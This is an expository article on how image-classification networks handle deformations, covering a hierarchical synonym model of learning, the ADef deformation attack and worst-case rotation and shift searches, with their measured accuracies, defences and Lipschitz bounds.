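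Each class generates a short sequence of high-level features, much as a dog consists of a head, a body and legs. Each feature generates a sequence of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Every feature has m equally likely versions at the level below, called synonyms. The model also inserts s₀ blank positions for each informative feature, so the informative features can move slightly without changing the class. This movement is a discrete version of a small deformation.

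Tomasini and Wyart tested trained networks by replacing synonyms in one experiment and moving features in another. Each time, they compared the resulting change in a layer's response with the distance between its responses to two different images. Networks became insensitive to both changes at about the same training set size, which was also the size at which the test error dropped. This held for VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and even fully connected networks.

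The network learns to ignore synonyms and positions in the same step because all versions of a feature, whatever their synonym and position, have the same correlation with the class label. With few training images, chance variation hides this correlation. With enough images, training can group all the versions together, so stability and accuracy can improve at the same time without either causing the other.

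The number of training images required grows in proportion to

(s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^L

for convolutional networks, where n_c is the number of classes. Networks whose filters have separate weights at every position need a number proportional to (s₀ + 1)^L n_c m^L, with a further factor that depends on L. With one blank per feature and five levels, the blanks multiply the requirement by 4 for the convolutional network and by 32 for the other. Tomasini and Wyart explain the exponent L by how rarely a single weight sees an informative feature, but they have no explanation for the exponent 2.

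The model's central prediction for photographs is that networks with a low test error should also be insensitive to exchanging synonyms, such as one typical dog's ear for another. Tomasini and Wyart did not test this because they had no procedure for making such replacements in real images. They suggested using diffusion-based image generators.

The model also does not explain why fully connected networks become less stable when trained on real images. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) attributes this to the units of such networks coming to point in only a few directions. A small set of directions works well if the label depends on only a few combinations of pixels, but it cannot represent near-invariance to deformations. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, concludes that a kernel method, which does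 not learn its features, may be the better choice in such cases. Learning features therefore improves stability only if the architecture can represent the invariance.

### Searching for the worst deformation

R_f describes the response to typical deformations. An attacker can instead search for the deformation that does the most damage. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) do this by calculating how moving each pixel slightly would change the difference between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one. They move the pixels in the direction that reduces this difference most, recalculate and repeat until the label changes. Most of the movement occurs at edges, where a small displacement changes the brightness most.

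The ADef attack deforms images to make a network misclassify them. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct label without moving any part of the image by more than 3 pixels. ADef succeeded on 98.9% of the ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, and on 99.8% for ResNet-101. In the successful attacks, the largest displacement per image averaged only about 0.6 pixels, and the deformations were almost imperceptible.

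Smoother displacement fields were less effective. When Alaifari and colleagues blurred the field with a Gaussian filter of width 8 pixels, the success rate against Inception-v3 fell to 67.5%, and the average largest displacement in successful attacks rose to 1.2 pixels. Some attacks changed the label but counted as failures because the deformation exceeded the 3-pixel limit.

This is expected if the change in a score is roughly a weighted sum of the displacements. With N independent displacements, a random field typically changes such a sum by only about 1/√N as much as the worst field of the same size. A 224-by-224-pixel image has two displacements per pixel, about 100,000 in total, so the worst field can change the score roughly 300 times as much as a random one. Smoothness leaves an attacker much less freedom. For the deformations of Petrini and colleagues with c = 3, eight numbers determine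 the field, so the ratio is only about three.

However, larger deformations can greatly reduce accuracy even when an attacker controls very few parameters. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used only rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image width. It compared random choices of these with a search over a grid of 775 combinations. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

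| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst transformation on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

These transformations look harmless to people, but they are not small by the theorems' definition. A 30° rotation has a deformation gradient of 0.52, just above the usual limit of 1/2. The shifts have a gradient of zero, but worst-case shifts alone reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 66.2%.

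In this setting, following the slope of the network's error, as ADef does, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 62.7%, while the grid search reduced it to 2.8%. Following the slope worked poorly because the error rises and falls irregularly as the image rotates. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no harmful deformation exists.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised worst-case accuracy to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues then generated ten random versions of each training image and trained on the one with the largest error. They also took a vote among the network's predictions for several random versions of each test image. Together, these raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

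Protecting networks against changes in pixel values had mixed effects. On MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues found that it reduced ADef's success rate from over 99% to between 7% and 20%, and worked better than training on ADef's own deformations. In Engstrom and colleagues' test, a similarly protected network had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one. The size of the deformations may explain the difference. ADef typically shifted points in the image by about one pixel, whereas a 30° rotation moves the corner of an MNIST image by about ten.

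### Which response a Lipschitz bound limits

A Lipschitz bound limits the worst case because its constant must hold for every permitted deformation. A small constant would therefore keep the typical response small, but the constant can be large even when the typical response is small. For example, a network with R_f = 0.01 can still change its answer when certain pixels move by half a pixel.

Average measurements can still be more useful than worst-case ones. Deformations in ordinary images are not selected to be the most harmful, so D_f better reflects what a recognition system encounters in ordinary use. A bound based on the product of spectral norms may be too large to be informative about either typical or worst-case deformations.

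Both kinds of test examine only disturbances that the researchers chose in advance. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an image that strongly activates one output unit of ResNet-50 and searches for images that differ from that image as much as possible while keeping the unit's response nearly the same. The images it found were further from the original in pixel distance than shifted, rotated or rescaled copies, yet they preserved the response better.

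The method mainly changed brightness and contrast when it maximised the difference in pixels, and texture and pose when it maximised the difference in the middle and late layers. Of these, only some changes of pose resemble the displacement fields in the stability theorems. A trained network can therefore be more invariant to changes these theorems do not describe than to the geometric transformations researchers usually test.
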